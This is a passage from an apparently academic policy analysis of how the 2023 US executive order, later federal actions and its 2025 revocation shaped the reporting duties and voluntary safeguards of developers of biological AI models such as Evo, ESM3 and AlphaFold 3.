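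In January 2024 Epoch AI knew of only one biological model above the threshold, xTrimoPGLM. Its developers were Chinese, so a US defence-production law would not easily reach them. More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold. Epoch AI also estimated that the compute used for biological models had been growing eight- to tenfold a year, so an American developer could reasonably have expected many of its competitors' next models, or its own, to cross the threshold within a year or so. However, growth had already slowed. Epoch AI's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, by Villalobos and Atanasov, drew on more than 360 models and found rapid scaling from 2017 to 2021, then a notable slowdown.

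Specialised tools that a university laboratory could afford were far below the threshold. RoseTTAFold took four weeks to train on eight processors. Even if those had been A100s running at full theoretical speed, they would have performed at most about 6 × 10²¹ operations, a sixteenth of the amount that required a report.

### Hard cases in the wording

Training a DNA model with 7 billion parameters on 2.5 trillion letters would take slightly more than the threshold of 10²³ operations, but the model would have fewer than the "tens of billions" of parameters in section 3(k)'s definition of a dual-use foundation model. Section 4.2(a) applies to developers of potential dual-use foundation models, so the developer could argue that it was exempt. But the interim rule in section 4.2(b) covers "any model" above the thresholds, and following that wording seems better for a temporary rule. The definition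 also requires training on "broad data", and protein or DNA sequences alone hardly qualify, so applying it strictly could leave the biological threshold with nothing to cover. The dispute over size mattered little for the largest models, because xTrimoPGLM, ESM3 and Evo 2 all have at least 40 billion parameters.

A non-profit builder such as the Arc Institute had a stronger argument that it did not have to report. The model-reporting duty applies only to "companies", whereas the next paragraph of the order, on large computing clusters, covers "companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities". Lawyers usually presume that drafters who use two different phrases side by side mean different things. On that reading, a university or non-profit institute did not have to report any model, whatever its size. However, the order does not define "company", and many non-profits are legally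 corporations, so the Department of Commerce had some discretion to include them.

The exemption would have covered a large part of the field. Universities produced the vast majority of the models in Epoch AI's later survey, although companies account for a much larger share of the best-known ones. When a university and a company built a model together, each might have claimed that the other was the developer. The separate duty to report computing clusters would not have made up for this, because it applied only to clusters with a capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, which Fist equated with about 50,000 leading chips. The 768 chips that trained xTrimoPGLM had about one four-hundredth of that capacity.

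Mixed training data created a larger gap. Galactica, a language model with 120 billion parameters, was trained with more than 10²³ operations on text and on protein and gene databases. Epoch AI concluded that the biological threshold probably didn't apply because most of the data was text. It then considered a general model trained with 10²⁵ operations on about ten trillion tokens. Even if the data included all of the roughly seven billion known protein sequences, about 1.4 trillion tokens, they would make up only 14 per cent of it. About 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations would then go into training on proteins, 14 times the biological threshold, but the company would not have to report the model.

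The order also leaves "primarily" undefined. Whether a model was trained primarily on biological sequence data could depend on whether officials counted tokens, computing time or files, and whether they treated a text model with later training on proteins as one model or two. The meaning of "sequence" is also uncertain. ESM3 learns from the structures and functions of proteins as well as their sequences, so a lawyer could question how much of its data was sequence data.

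Finally, a company could avoid reporting by stopping a training run just below the threshold. ESM-2 would have crossed it with about ten more passes through its data, and leaving out a few passes at the end of a run rarely makes much difference to a model. Heim and Koessler consider compute thresholds hard to evade because a developer who uses less compute generally gets a weaker model. This argument is sound for large reductions but weak for a run that would otherwise exceed the threshold by 10 per cent. A company that trimmed its run this way would have limited itself because of federal policy without making its model noticeably safer.

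Other developers can also build on a model that stays below the threshold. In Epoch AI's later survey, 253 of the 1,196 models were fine-tuned versions of earlier ones, and 58 of these started from ESM-2. The order does not specify whether a developer who fine-tunes a model must add the original training compute to its own. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, while an explanatory passage in the European Union's AI Act also counts later training.

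### Compute as a measure of biological risk

Compute thresholds appeal to regulators because they are easy to administer. A developer can estimate a model's training compute in advance and calculate it easily afterwards, and the company that supplies the chips can check the figure without seeing the model. Training costs also rise with compute, so a compute threshold tends to spare small developers. Heim and Koessler argue that, for general-purpose models, compute is also an indicator of risk. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and how well it predicts its data. Better prediction tends to bring greater abilities, some of them dangerous.

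Even so, Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute only as a first filter, to identify models that deserve closer examination, and to choose safeguards based on tests. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, also from 2024, reaches a similar conclusion. It describes compute as a "very imperfect proxy" for risk and approves of the order for using compute mainly as a filter.

Heim and Koessler were unsure that a compute threshold made sense for biological models. They found few studies of scaling laws for these models, and thought that data quality mattered much more to them than to general models. They also worried that specialised tools need so little compute that any threshold low enough to cover them would cover a great many developers. They were more open to a threshold for large models trained on sequences, such as ESM3, which are closer to what the order's drafters seem to have been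 targeting.

One experiment suggests that size matters surprisingly little in protein models. *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?* (2024) describes a model with 35 million parameters trained for one hour on a single chip. Its perplexity, roughly the number of amino acids that remain plausible at each position given the model's predictions, was 11.43 (lower is better). The largest ESM-2, with more than 400 times as many parameters, scored 10.98, and the reported score for xTrimoPGLM was 10.81.

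Perplexity, though, measures how well a model predicts natural proteins and is only a weak guide to how useful it is for designing new ones. *xTrimoPGLM* reports that its model beat the best earlier methods on 15 of 18 tasks, so the extra compute probably helped. Neither comparison tested an ability that would help someone make a weapon. In its later survey, Epoch AI judged that a lack of good data was holding biological models back more than a lack of compute, and that compute might be even less relevant to misuse.

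*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original training compute. For Evo 2, that would be at most 2.2 × 10²² operations, well below the threshold. If another team had later fine-tuned the model on viruses that infect humans, it would not have had to report this unless officials also counted the original training.

The same paper quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who called fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Heim and Koessler reply that she overlooks the limited role these thresholds play in existing rules, and that regulators can update them. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to revise its technical conditions regularly. But Hooker's objection is stronger against the biological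 threshold than against the general one, because revising the number would not help much if the most worrying biological models are small ones trained on unusual data.

*AI and biosecurity* (2024), a policy paper, proposes a different test. Oversight would begin with models trained on very large amounts of biological data using very large amounts of compute, such as 10²⁶ operations. It would also cover models that use less compute but are trained on especially sensitive biological data that is not widely available. None of the four models in the table comes close to 10²⁶ operations, so they would need oversight only if they were trained on such data. Carter and Butchello's risk levels likewise do not treat size alone as a danger.

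A test based on data fits the danger better, but somebody has to decide which data are sensitive. A test based on what a model can do would be better still, but developers can't run one until they have at least partly trained the model. Heim and Koessler also point out that companies can choose tests that make them look good. Tests for biological models are also immature, and *We need more empirical research on biological AI models*, a 2026 forum post, still describes basic measurements as missing. It also lists the recent growth in evaluations of general-purpose AI, so the gap exists partly because biological models have received less attention. In 2023, the Department of Commerce had 90 days to start collecting reports, so it could not have waited for researchers to close the gap.

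### Reporting now, regulation perhaps later

The order did not require a company to obtain approval before releasing a model, or to leave out data, withhold weights or vet users. Scharre noted in CNAS's annotations that it also did not address what would happen if officials thought a company's safety measures were inadequate. The order required companies to share the results of red-team tests but did not clearly require them to run the tests, although the headline summary of Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* referred to "mandatory red-team testing" for models larger than GPT-4.

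NIST had 270 days, until late July 2024, to write guidance on red-teaming. Until then, companies had to give the government the results of any tests they had conducted on whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. This may have given companies a reason not to test their models, since a company that ran no tests would have nothing to report.

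Heim and Koessler expected the opposite. They argued that the reporting duty would strongly push companies to test, because a blank report would make them look irresponsible. This is plausible for a large AI company that already employs testers and deals regularly with officials, but less so for a small biotechnology company with no biosecurity specialist. The small company could truthfully say that there was no agreed way to test a protein model. NIST's guidance would have weakened that excuse if it covered biological models as well as chatbots.

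The trigger also did not exempt developers who limited themselves. Under section 3(k), a model with safeguards against misuse still counted as a dual-use foundation model. Excluding viral sequences from the training data would not bring a model below the threshold unless this also made the training run much smaller. A company could describe such measures in its report and hope for goodwill, but the only sure way to avoid having to report was to use less compute.

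Section 4.4(a) gave developers a reason to expect stricter rules. It required the Secretary of Homeland Security to report to the president within 180 days, by late April 2024, on which types of AI model might present chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The Secretary also had to recommend how the government should regulate or oversee the training, deployment, publication and use of such models, and which safety evaluations and guardrails it should require. Developers can limit themselves at each of these stages. Rules could require them to exclude data from training, restrict open weights at publication, or manage access during deployment and use.

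The secretary also had to consult AI companies, academics and outside evaluators. A developer that wanted to shape a future rule could use this consultation to present evidence that its own safeguards worked. The order separately commissioned the National Academies study, which would recommend ways to reduce the risks from models trained on biological data. That study did not appear until 2025.

Part of the commissioned study concerned biological data that the government hosts, funds or owns, especially data on pathogens. Another provision directed agencies to review the security risks of releasing their data, including its possible use to train AI systems. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) notes that the government owns or helps fund some of the largest biological databases. Restricting new pathogen data could affect every developer that relied on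 those databases, including the non-profits and universities that the reporting duty may not have covered. The government could do much less about sequences that developers had already downloaded.

Section 4.4(a) was a broad but vague signal to developers. It identified activities that officials might regulate but did not specify which viruses a developer should exclude, which users it should vet or which tests it should run. By building safeguards immediately, a developer risked building the wrong ones. The Department of Homeland Security could recommend rules, but binding rules would need authority from existing law or from Congress. The Defense Production Act was a more natural basis for collecting information than for restricting what scientists publish. The order required reports and asked for advice on the models themselves, but it was firmer about DNA synthesis, for which it told agencies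 to make screening a condition of research funding.

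## 2024: the unfinished federal rule and the limits developers adopted

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's first deadline, the Commerce Department issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. The order called for continuing reports, so in September the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers export controls, proposed a permanent regulation. By then, the developers of several prominent biological models had decided which data to leave out and whether to publish the models' weights.

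### A draft rule without the biological threshold

BIS published its proposal in the Federal Register on 11 September 2024. The draft would have required reports on any training run above 10²⁶ operations and on very large computing clusters. BIS acknowledged the order's lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained primarily on biological sequences, but wrote only that these models "will be addressed in a separate survey". It did not give a date for the survey or describe its questions. Under the draft, the developer of a biological model would have had to report a training run only if it used more than 90 times as much compute as ESM3's.

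A developer could reasonably conclude that Commerce still intended to ask about biological models, but not that a lasting regulation for them was close. The department might also send the survey with little warning, since it had issued the January one months before publishing any draft rule. Until it did, developers had no text to comment on and could prepare only by guessing the questions from the order.

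BIS did not name the companies that received the January survey. The only biological model then known to have used more than 10²³ operations in training was Chinese. But the survey also covered plans, so the recipients could have included an American company planning a model that large, as EvolutionaryScale presumably was.

The draft clarified some of the order's wording, at least for general models. BIS defined "company" to include non-profit organisations, and gave academic institutions and research centres as examples. If it had used the same definition for biology, the Arc Institute's non-profit status would not have exempted it from reporting. BIS also counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, which matches the usual formula for estimating compute. It counted fine-tuning as training but applied the threshold to each training run, so a laboratory that fine-tuned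 another developer's model apparently would not have had to add that developer's operations to its own.

Companies above the thresholds would have had to email BIS every quarter about the training runs they planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions on the subjects listed in the order, allowed 30 days for answers and kept the answers confidential. It believed that at most 15 companies, all well-resourced technology firms, were above the thresholds, and it estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. Split equally among 15 companies, that would be about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time, and would cost each company less than $70,000 even at $200 an hour. A company would therefore gain very little by changing a model to avoid reporting, although it might dislike showing officials its unreleased plans or worry about what they would require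 next.

BIS based its authority on a provision of the Defense Production Act that lets the president collect information, including for studies of the defence industry. It argued that the armed forces would need advanced AI, and that the government had to know whether the models were reliable and whether adversaries could use them to develop weapons. The drafters seem to have given little thought to biological models. BIS wrote that the order's minimum threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". That was fair for the general threshold, but ESM3 had already exceeded the biological one tenfold.

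The comment period closed on 11 October, less than four weeks before the presidential election. BIS could hardly have finished the rule before the result was known, so any company still deciding whether to invest in compliance had a strong reason to wait.

### Recommendations, questions and voluntary tests

The Department of Homeland Security's recommendations, which the order had also required, were much closer to the limits that developers of biological models can choose for themselves. The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office completed the 24-page report in late April, and the department released it on 21 June, according to MeriTalk.

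The office wanted criteria for excluding or protecting sensitive data, such as sequences associated with disease or toxicity, in public databases that AI could train on, according to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*. Excluding data from those databases would have affected every developer that relied on them for new data. The office also recommended "granular release practices" for source code and weights, which presumably means releasing some parts of a model and restricting others. It raised the idea of customer checks for high-risk tools and proposed a standard framework for outside testing before release. Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) adds that the office called for federal guidance on biological design tools and biological foundation models.

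None of this was binding. The office acknowledged that the country had no overarching legal framework for AI research, and it looked to existing law, such as export controls and foreign investment rules, to fill some of the gaps. Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office, also mentioned copyright enforcement in an interview with FedScoop. If officials were considering copyright law as a biosecurity measure, they were probably not close to issuing a rule. Even so, the report showed developers which measures the government favoured, and they could adopt several of them without waiting for a regulation. It was a better guide than the Commerce draft for companies that wanted to prepare early.

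On 4 October, the US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of CAISI, asked the public 23 questions in NIST's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024) and allowed 60 days for answers. The questions covered training data, the security of weights, access through a developer's own servers, output filters, and datasets that could make a model more dangerous through fine-tuning. The institute set no compute threshold, so the questions applied to small university models as well as to ESM3. It made no proposals and said only that the answers might inform its approach to testing and safeguards. A developer could infer that officials had not decided how to test biological models or which safeguards worked, and that evidence from its own models might influence them.

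In its *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security recommended scrutiny for three groups of biological models: those trained with more than 10²³ operations, those whose developers claimed a worrying capability, and those trained on highly sensitive biological data. It wanted AISI to develop a common set of tests, so that developers would all face the same standard and would not each have to devise their own. It also asked for tools that would let officials check whether developers had left out the data they said they had, instead of taking their word for it.

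Protein designers also replied, through Rosetta Commons (2025), a community of laboratories that develop protein-modelling software. Their reply drew on a roundtable in August 2024, a workshop in Copenhagen that November and a survey of the community's members. These scientists were plainly trying to influence federal policy, but they would also have been the obvious people to consult.

On 24 October, the White House (2024) issued a national security memorandum, the administration's last major statement on the subject that year. It gave OSTP, the staff of the National Security Council and the White House pandemic office 540 days to write guidance on promoting the benefits and reducing the risks of in silico research, meaning research done wholly by computer. The deadline fell in April 2026, well into the next presidential term. The memorandum did not make the guidance a funding condition.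 However, the guidance had to draw on the federal policy for research on dangerous pathogens, which did apply to funded work, so a university laboratory might reasonably have expected similar requirements for its models.

The memorandum also gave the National Science Foundation 180 days to try to convene universities and scientific publishers on voluntary standards for publishing computational models and data in biology and chemistry. Such standards could have mattered more to academic developers than a reporting rule, because a laboratory that withholds a model's weights for security reasons risks breaking a journal's sharing rules and losing the publication. Standards accepted by the journals could have removed that risk.

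Testing of private models remained voluntary. The AI Safety Institute had to seek companies' cooperation in testing at least two frontier models. It also had to publish guidance on measuring whether a model could help someone develop biological weapons. Only federal agencies that developed and released their own biological models had to follow the guidance, and only "as appropriate and feasible". A private developer could infer that the administration wanted its help and that any requirement would come slowly.

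### The protein designers' pledge

Protein designers had started discussing regulation before any of these documents appeared. The Institute for Protein Design held a summit on AI safety in October 2023, and MR Online reports that it focused on whether protein design needed regulation and, if so, how much. Biden signed the order on 30 October, so the organisers must have begun planning the summit before then. They may still have expected federal action, because the White House had obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies that summer.

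The discussions produced a statement of values, principles and commitments, which the scientists announced on 8 March 2024. UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* reports that the first signatories included more than 100 senior scientists from over 20 countries. A week later, Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024) put the number at 154. The Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* gives a total of over 170 for the year, including the institute's director, David Baker, who shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry that October. However, MR Online notes that no organisation was represented, so the pledge did not commit a university or company even if its leading scientists had signed.

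The signatories made ten commitments, according to *Toward Managing AI Bio Risk*. They promised to "refrain from research that is likely to cause overall harm", to report worrying research practices and to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. GeekWire reports that the statement also called for safety and security reviews of new models before release. According to The Decoder, the scientists generally favoured openness but accepted that developers should restrict access to a system with unresolved risks. They did not commit to excluding particular viruses from training data or to keeping any existing model private.

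Most laboratories could have kept these promises with little difficulty. Buying DNA from a supplier that screens orders might mean changing suppliers or waiting longer. Laboratories could make their pre-release reviews as thorough or as brief as they liked, because no outside body checked them. King and Lenox found that chemical companies' codes were hard to sustain without sanctions, and the protein designers' pledge also had none. But protein design is a small field where reputation matters, so a scientist who publicly broke the pledge might lose collaborators.

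The scientists also argued in the statement that a designed protein cannot cause harm until somebody makes it, so they called the manufacture of synthetic DNA "a key biosecurity checkpoint". On the day of the announcement, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, recommended controlling protein synthesis machines, "not the AI research itself", in a post reproduced by DailyAI. He said he had promoted the same idea at the UK's AI Safety Summit, held in early November 2023, just after Biden signed the order. The post shows that LeCun wanted to steer regulation away from models, but it does not establish that the signatories shared his aim.

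GeekWire compared the process with the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists drew up safety guidelines for genetic engineering. The National Institutes of Health soon turned much of that advice into requirements for the research it funded. In 2024, the federal government was moving towards similar requirements for DNA purchases, so the protein designers were volunteering to do something that many of them would soon have to do. The AI Safety Institute cited the designers' statement in its October request as a step that the scientific community had already taken.

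### What Evo, ESM3 and AlphaFold 3 held back

Evo's developers posted their paper on the first model in February 2024, before the pledge. They trained the model on the genomes of bacteria, archaea and the viruses that infect them, but left out viruses that infect eukaryotes. The exclusion gave them no obvious commercial advantage and made the model less useful for research on human viruses, which suggests that they were worried about misuse. But eukaryotic viruses were also easy to leave out, because a model of microbial genomes had little need for them.

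The biological-sequence trigger can't have given Evo's developers much reason to act. Evo has 7 billion parameters and processed about 300 billion DNA letters in training. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per letter, that comes to about 1.3 × 10²² operations, roughly an eighth of the 10²³ threshold.

ESM3 is a harder case because an American company, EvolutionaryScale, built it and its largest version was well above the threshold. The company published only the filtered ESM3-open, with about 1.4 billion parameters, and kept the 98-billion-parameter version on its own service.

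The filter had a clear security purpose, and the developers tested whether it worked. As the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains, they used results from deep mutational scanning, in which a laboratory makes many slightly altered versions of a protein and measures the effect of each change. They compared how well two versions of ESM3 predicted these effects without being trained on the measurements. One version had been trained without sequences resembling potentially dangerous viral proteins, and the other had been trained with them. The filtered version performed worse mainly on viral proteins. Since the comparison required an unfiltered model, EvolutionaryScale evidently did not rule out building one, and used the filter to limit what it gave away.

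EvolutionaryScale's motive for keeping the largest version of the model on its own servers is much more ambiguous. The decision prevented outsiders from fine-tuning the model on dangerous viruses, but it also let the venture-funded start-up charge for access, which would have been a good reason to do it even without any concern about biosecurity.

Several of EvolutionaryScale's founders had earlier built ESM-2 at Meta, which published the weights of even the largest version and did not apply a filter comparable to ESM3's. The executive order, Evo's exclusion of viruses and the March pledge all came between the two models, and any of them might have encouraged the change. But the founders had also moved from a large technology firm to a start-up, and ESM3 could do more than ESM-2, so the order is only one of several possible explanations.

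The two exclusions also followed different rules. Evo's makers excluded viruses based on the organisms they infect, while EvolutionaryScale excluded sequences resembling worrying proteins. Their choices might have been more alike if both had been preparing for an expected federal standard on training data, but there was no such standard in early 2024. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) later proposed one. It would put general sequence data from viruses that infect eukaryotes in the lowest of four restricted levels, and data more directly linked to dangerous traits, such as laboratory measurements of how a mutation affects a virus's ability to spread, in the higher ones. Under this scheme, Evo's makers had excluded a very large amount of relatively low-risk data. The paper cautions that the ranking needs testing, because some models already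 predict viral fitness from sequences alone.

Google DeepMind seems to have limited access to AlphaFold 3 mainly for commercial reasons. When the company announced the model in May 2024, it withheld the code and offered a free server for non-commercial research, with a daily limit on predictions. In November it published the code and let academics apply for the weights, again for non-commercial use only. Its sister company, Isomorphic Labs, uses AlphaFold to find new drugs, and open access would have helped Isomorphic's competitors.

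The November terms also suggest that misuse was not Google DeepMind's chief concern. They let academics run the model on their own computers, where the company could not see their requests, but still barred drug companies from using it. Security may have contributed to the original decision to offer only a server. Google DeepMind had promised in May to make the change within six months, so the presidential election, held days before the weights became available, can't account for it.

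### Matching the limits to the federal calendar

Most of the developers' decisions came before the federal documents that might have prompted them.

| Date | Federal government | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Biden signs the executive order | Protein designers hold their safety summit |
| January 2024 | Commerce issues its mandatory survey | |
| February 2024 | | Evo appears, without viruses that infect eukaryotes |
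| March 2024 | | Protein designers announce their pledge |
| April 2024 | OSTP issues a framework for screening synthetic DNA; Homeland Security completes its report | |
| May 2024 | | Google DeepMind publishes AlphaFold 3 without its code |
| June 2024 | Homeland Security publishes its report | |
| By early July 2024 | | EvolutionaryScale describes ESM3 |
| September 2024 | BIS proposes its reporting rule | |
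| October 2024 | The AI Safety Institute requests information; the White House issues its memorandum | |
| November 2024 | | Academics can apply for AlphaFold 3's weights |

EvolutionaryScale's preprint is dated 2 July, 11 days after Homeland Security published its recommendations. A company cannot choose its data, train a large model and test it in 11 days, so the published recommendations did not lead to the filter. EvolutionaryScale could have heard about the ideas earlier, because the order had required the department to consult AI companies, but the dates don't show that it did. The summit is the only one of the developers' acts that was clearly being planned before the order. Evo's makers may also have chosen their data by then, since they published less than four months later.

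Avoiding a rule is the least convincing motive for the limits on individual models. Reporting would have required little effort, adding safeguards would not have exempted a developer from it, and no single laboratory had much influence over whether Commerce finished the regulation. That motive fits the March pledge better, because so many leaders of the field acted together, after a meeting that had discussed whether they needed regulation at all. In Lyon and Maxwell's theory, an industry benefits most when a small concession satisfies its critics. Promising to buy DNA from suppliers that screen orders would be such a concession, particularly if it helped persuade officials not to regulate the models. But the scientists may equally have proposed it because they believed DNA synthesis was the right stage to control.

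The same promise is also consistent with preparing for federal requirements. The order had already told agencies to make synthesis screening a condition of research funding, and OSTP issued the framework for it the month after the pledge. A university laboratory that changed suppliers in March would have been ready for that condition. EvolutionaryScale had reason to prepare too. Its comparison of filtered and unfiltered models provided the test results and safeguards that a report to Commerce would have had to describe, and the company also published ESM3's training compute. But scientists routinely publish such figures and tests, so the paper would probably have included them even if the company had not been thinking about Commerce.

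The record better supports shaping, at least in its effects. Five months after the ESM3 preprint, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security cited the preprint's test as a model for federal evaluations and recommended that developers of protein and genome models run similar tests. EvolutionaryScale had shown that a developer could remove worrying data without ruining a model, much as DuPont's pledge had shown that a company could stop making CFCs. If officials had required the test, EvolutionaryScale would already have known how to run it, while its competitors would have had to learn. This doesn't show whether the company wanted that outcome.

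None of these political motives explains the limits on Evo or AlphaFold 3 well. Evo was too small to require reporting and its makers released it for free, while Google DeepMind had a drug-discovery business to protect. If the chance of a federal rule fell, Evo's makers would have no political reason to train their next model on the viruses they had left out, and Google DeepMind would have no new reason to open AlphaFold 3 to drug companies.

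## Early 2025: the order is revoked and Evo 2 is released

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. The revocation is one line in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), Executive Order 14148, which cancels 78 actions of the previous administration on subjects from refugees to Arctic drilling. The order's statement of purpose criticises diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy but does not mention AI. Developers did not learn why the president objected to his predecessor's AI policy, or what would happen to the work agencies had already done under it, until he issued a second order three days later.

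### What ended and what went to review

The revocation ended the president's instruction to the Commerce Department to require reports, along with the biological-sequence trigger, but left the department's power to ask questions in place. In its September 2024 draft rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) traced its authority to the Defense Production Act and to Executive Order 13603, an older order that delegated the president's powers under the Act. Order 13603 was not among the 78 actions that Trump cancelled. On BIS's reading of the law, Commerce could still have surveyed developers of biological models in February 2025, but the new president did not want it to.

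The White House issued the second order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Executive Order 14179), on 23 January 2025. It required three presidential advisers to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order and identify any measure that was an obstacle to "America's global AI dominance". The responsible agency then had to suspend, revise or rescind that measure, or propose doing so, as far as the law allowed. Until this was done, the agency had to grant every available exemption. The order lists national security as one purpose of AI dominance, so an official could have defended a biosecurity measure on that ground.

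The order set no deadline for the review. It gave the same advisers 180 days, until 22 July, to write an AI action plan, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* treated the review as also lasting 180 days. During those six months, developers could not be sure which parts of the old policy would survive.

In *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) expected finished documents to survive the order's revocation, but thought continuing programmes, guidelines and regulations were vulnerable. By that reasoning, developers could still read Homeland Security's 2024 recommendations on biological models, but no agency had to act on them. The framework for screening synthetic DNA also came under review, and the president addressed it in a May 2025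 order on biological research.

The draft reporting rule had no legal force because BIS had not finished it when Biden left office. On 20 January, Trump froze pending regulations until his own officials had reviewed them. ARI thought the rule was unlikely to survive in its existing form, partly because some Republicans in Congress considered it a misuse of the Defense Production Act. In February 2026, a public tracker of federal rules still listed no final version. The freeze changed little for developers of biological models, because the draft had left them for a separate survey.

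The freeze also stopped a proposed rule that would have made American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large AI models on their computers. The rule might have given officials some information about a Chinese developer that rented American computers, which the separate duty on companies could not easily do.

The US AI Safety Institute survived because the Commerce Department had created it under powers that predated the revoked order, and Order 14179 does not mention it. The institute had received answers to its 23 questions about biological and chemical models only weeks before the change of president, and it did not yet know whether the new administration wanted it to use them.

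### The memorandum that lasted until 2026

The national security memorandum of October 2024 remained in force for much longer. Order 14148 did not rescind it, but required the national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend within 45 days which ones to rescind. The Council on Foreign Relations thought the new administration might keep most of the October memorandum, because the Biden administration had also wanted the United States to lead in AI.

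In *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, Biden (2024) had given agencies a series of tasks on biological and chemical risks. The deadlines, counted from the memorandum's date of issue, all fell under Trump.

| Due date | Task | Who had to do it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 April 2025 | Publish guidance on measuring whether a model could help someone develop biological weapons | AI Safety Institute |
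| 22 April 2025 | Try to convene universities and publishers on standards for publishing biological models and data | National Science Foundation |
| 22 May 2025 | Plan classified tests of whether advanced models create or worsen biological and chemical threats | Energy Department, Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute |
| 21 June 2025 | Support tools for screening in silico research and orders for synthetic DNA | Agencies developing AI systems trained on biological or chemical data |
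| 21 July 2025 | Set up a pilot project with facilities for classified tests | Energy Department |
| 17 April 2026 | Write guidance on the benefits and risks of in silico research | OSTP, National Security Council staff and the White House pandemic office |

The last task gave university laboratories a formal reason to expect federal guidance on their computational work for more than a year after the reporting trigger ended. But they also had reason to doubt that expectation, because the officials responsible for the guidance worked for a president who had ordered a search for obstacles to AI.

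On 5 June 2026, seven weeks after the last deadline, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded and replaced the 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance. The published text deals mainly with how the armed forces and intelligence agencies should buy, test and use AI. It contains no tasks on biological or chemical risks, although it provides for a classified annex that might. In a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House complained that the old memorandum had imposed "ideological mandates" and made the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. Neither complaint concerns the biological tasks, which seem to have ended because the administration disliked the memorandum for other reasons.

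### The argument over the repeal

The administration argued that the Biden order slowed American AI and built political views into it. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Ends Biden Era AI Executive Order*, the Republican Party's 2024 platform had promised to repeal the order, which the party said stifled innovation. Order 14179 also refers to barriers to innovation and calls for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a December 2025 order, Trump called the policy he had revoked an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

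That objection is hard to reconcile with the reporting duty, which would have taken companies little time. It is stronger if it concerns the rules that might have followed, because a developer could not estimate the cost of rules that nobody had written. A start-up deciding whether to publish a model may have cared more about ending that uncertainty than about saving hours on reports.

Among critics of the repeal, the Council on Foreign Relations argued that revoking the order changed little by itself, because agencies had essentially completed its tasks. This is true of much of the order but less true of its provisions on biological models, because Commerce had not finished its rule and, as far as the public record shows, had not sent the separate survey. ARI was more worried about what the administration might do next. It warned that closing the AI Safety Institute would leave a gap in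 the testing of advanced models, which would harm both industry and the public.

ARI also pointed out that it had helped lead a coalition of more than 45 companies, universities and other groups, including Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, that wanted Congress to authorise the institute in law. These companies evidently did not regard every federal role in AI safety as a burden, although an institute that runs voluntary tests burdens them much less than a mandatory rule would.

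### Losing an expectation

In 2024, a developer could see how reporting might lead to regulation. The Commerce Department would learn which large biological models existed and how their developers had tested them, and the AI Safety Institute would work out which tests and safeguards were useful. Agencies could then turn Homeland Security's recommendations into requirements where they had the authority. In January 2025, Trump ended the reporting and left the other steps to officials who were under orders to remove obstacles to AI development.

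The Council on Foreign Relations described three courses the administration might take: keep the policies that supported American leadership and cut the reporting requirements, repeal all the main policies and start again, or repeal them without a replacement. None of the three involved Commerce finishing its rule. The second left open the possibility of new requirements, and *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* (2025), a legal analysis in the National Law Review, said that the full effect of the revocation was still being assessed. A developer could reasonably conclude that a federal rule on biological models was unlikely for some years but still possible.

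That change could affect even a developer that had never had to report anything. The invented company from earlier could spend $1 million on a system for vetting users, which would save it $5 million if a rule later required one. If it put the chance of such a rule at 30 per cent in 2024, the expected saving was $1.5 million, so the system was worth building. If it put the chance at 5 per cent in February 2025, the expected saving was only $250,000, so it should have dropped the plan.

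The Republican platform had announced the repeal in July 2024, and the November election made it very likely, so few developers would have revised their estimate all at once on 20 January. A company that followed politics would have begun to doubt that the reporting rule would last in the summer and stopped any preparations for it in November. This makes it hard to judge the revocation's effect by comparing what developers did before and after it, because some of their decisions in late 2024 may already have anticipated it.

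### The National Academies and the limits of current tools

The National Academies carried out its study at the request of the Department of Defense and published it in March 2025, about seven weeks after Trump revoked the Biden order that had called for it. The study's chapter on promoting and protecting innovation still opens by citing both that order and the 2024 memorandum, although the order was no longer in force.

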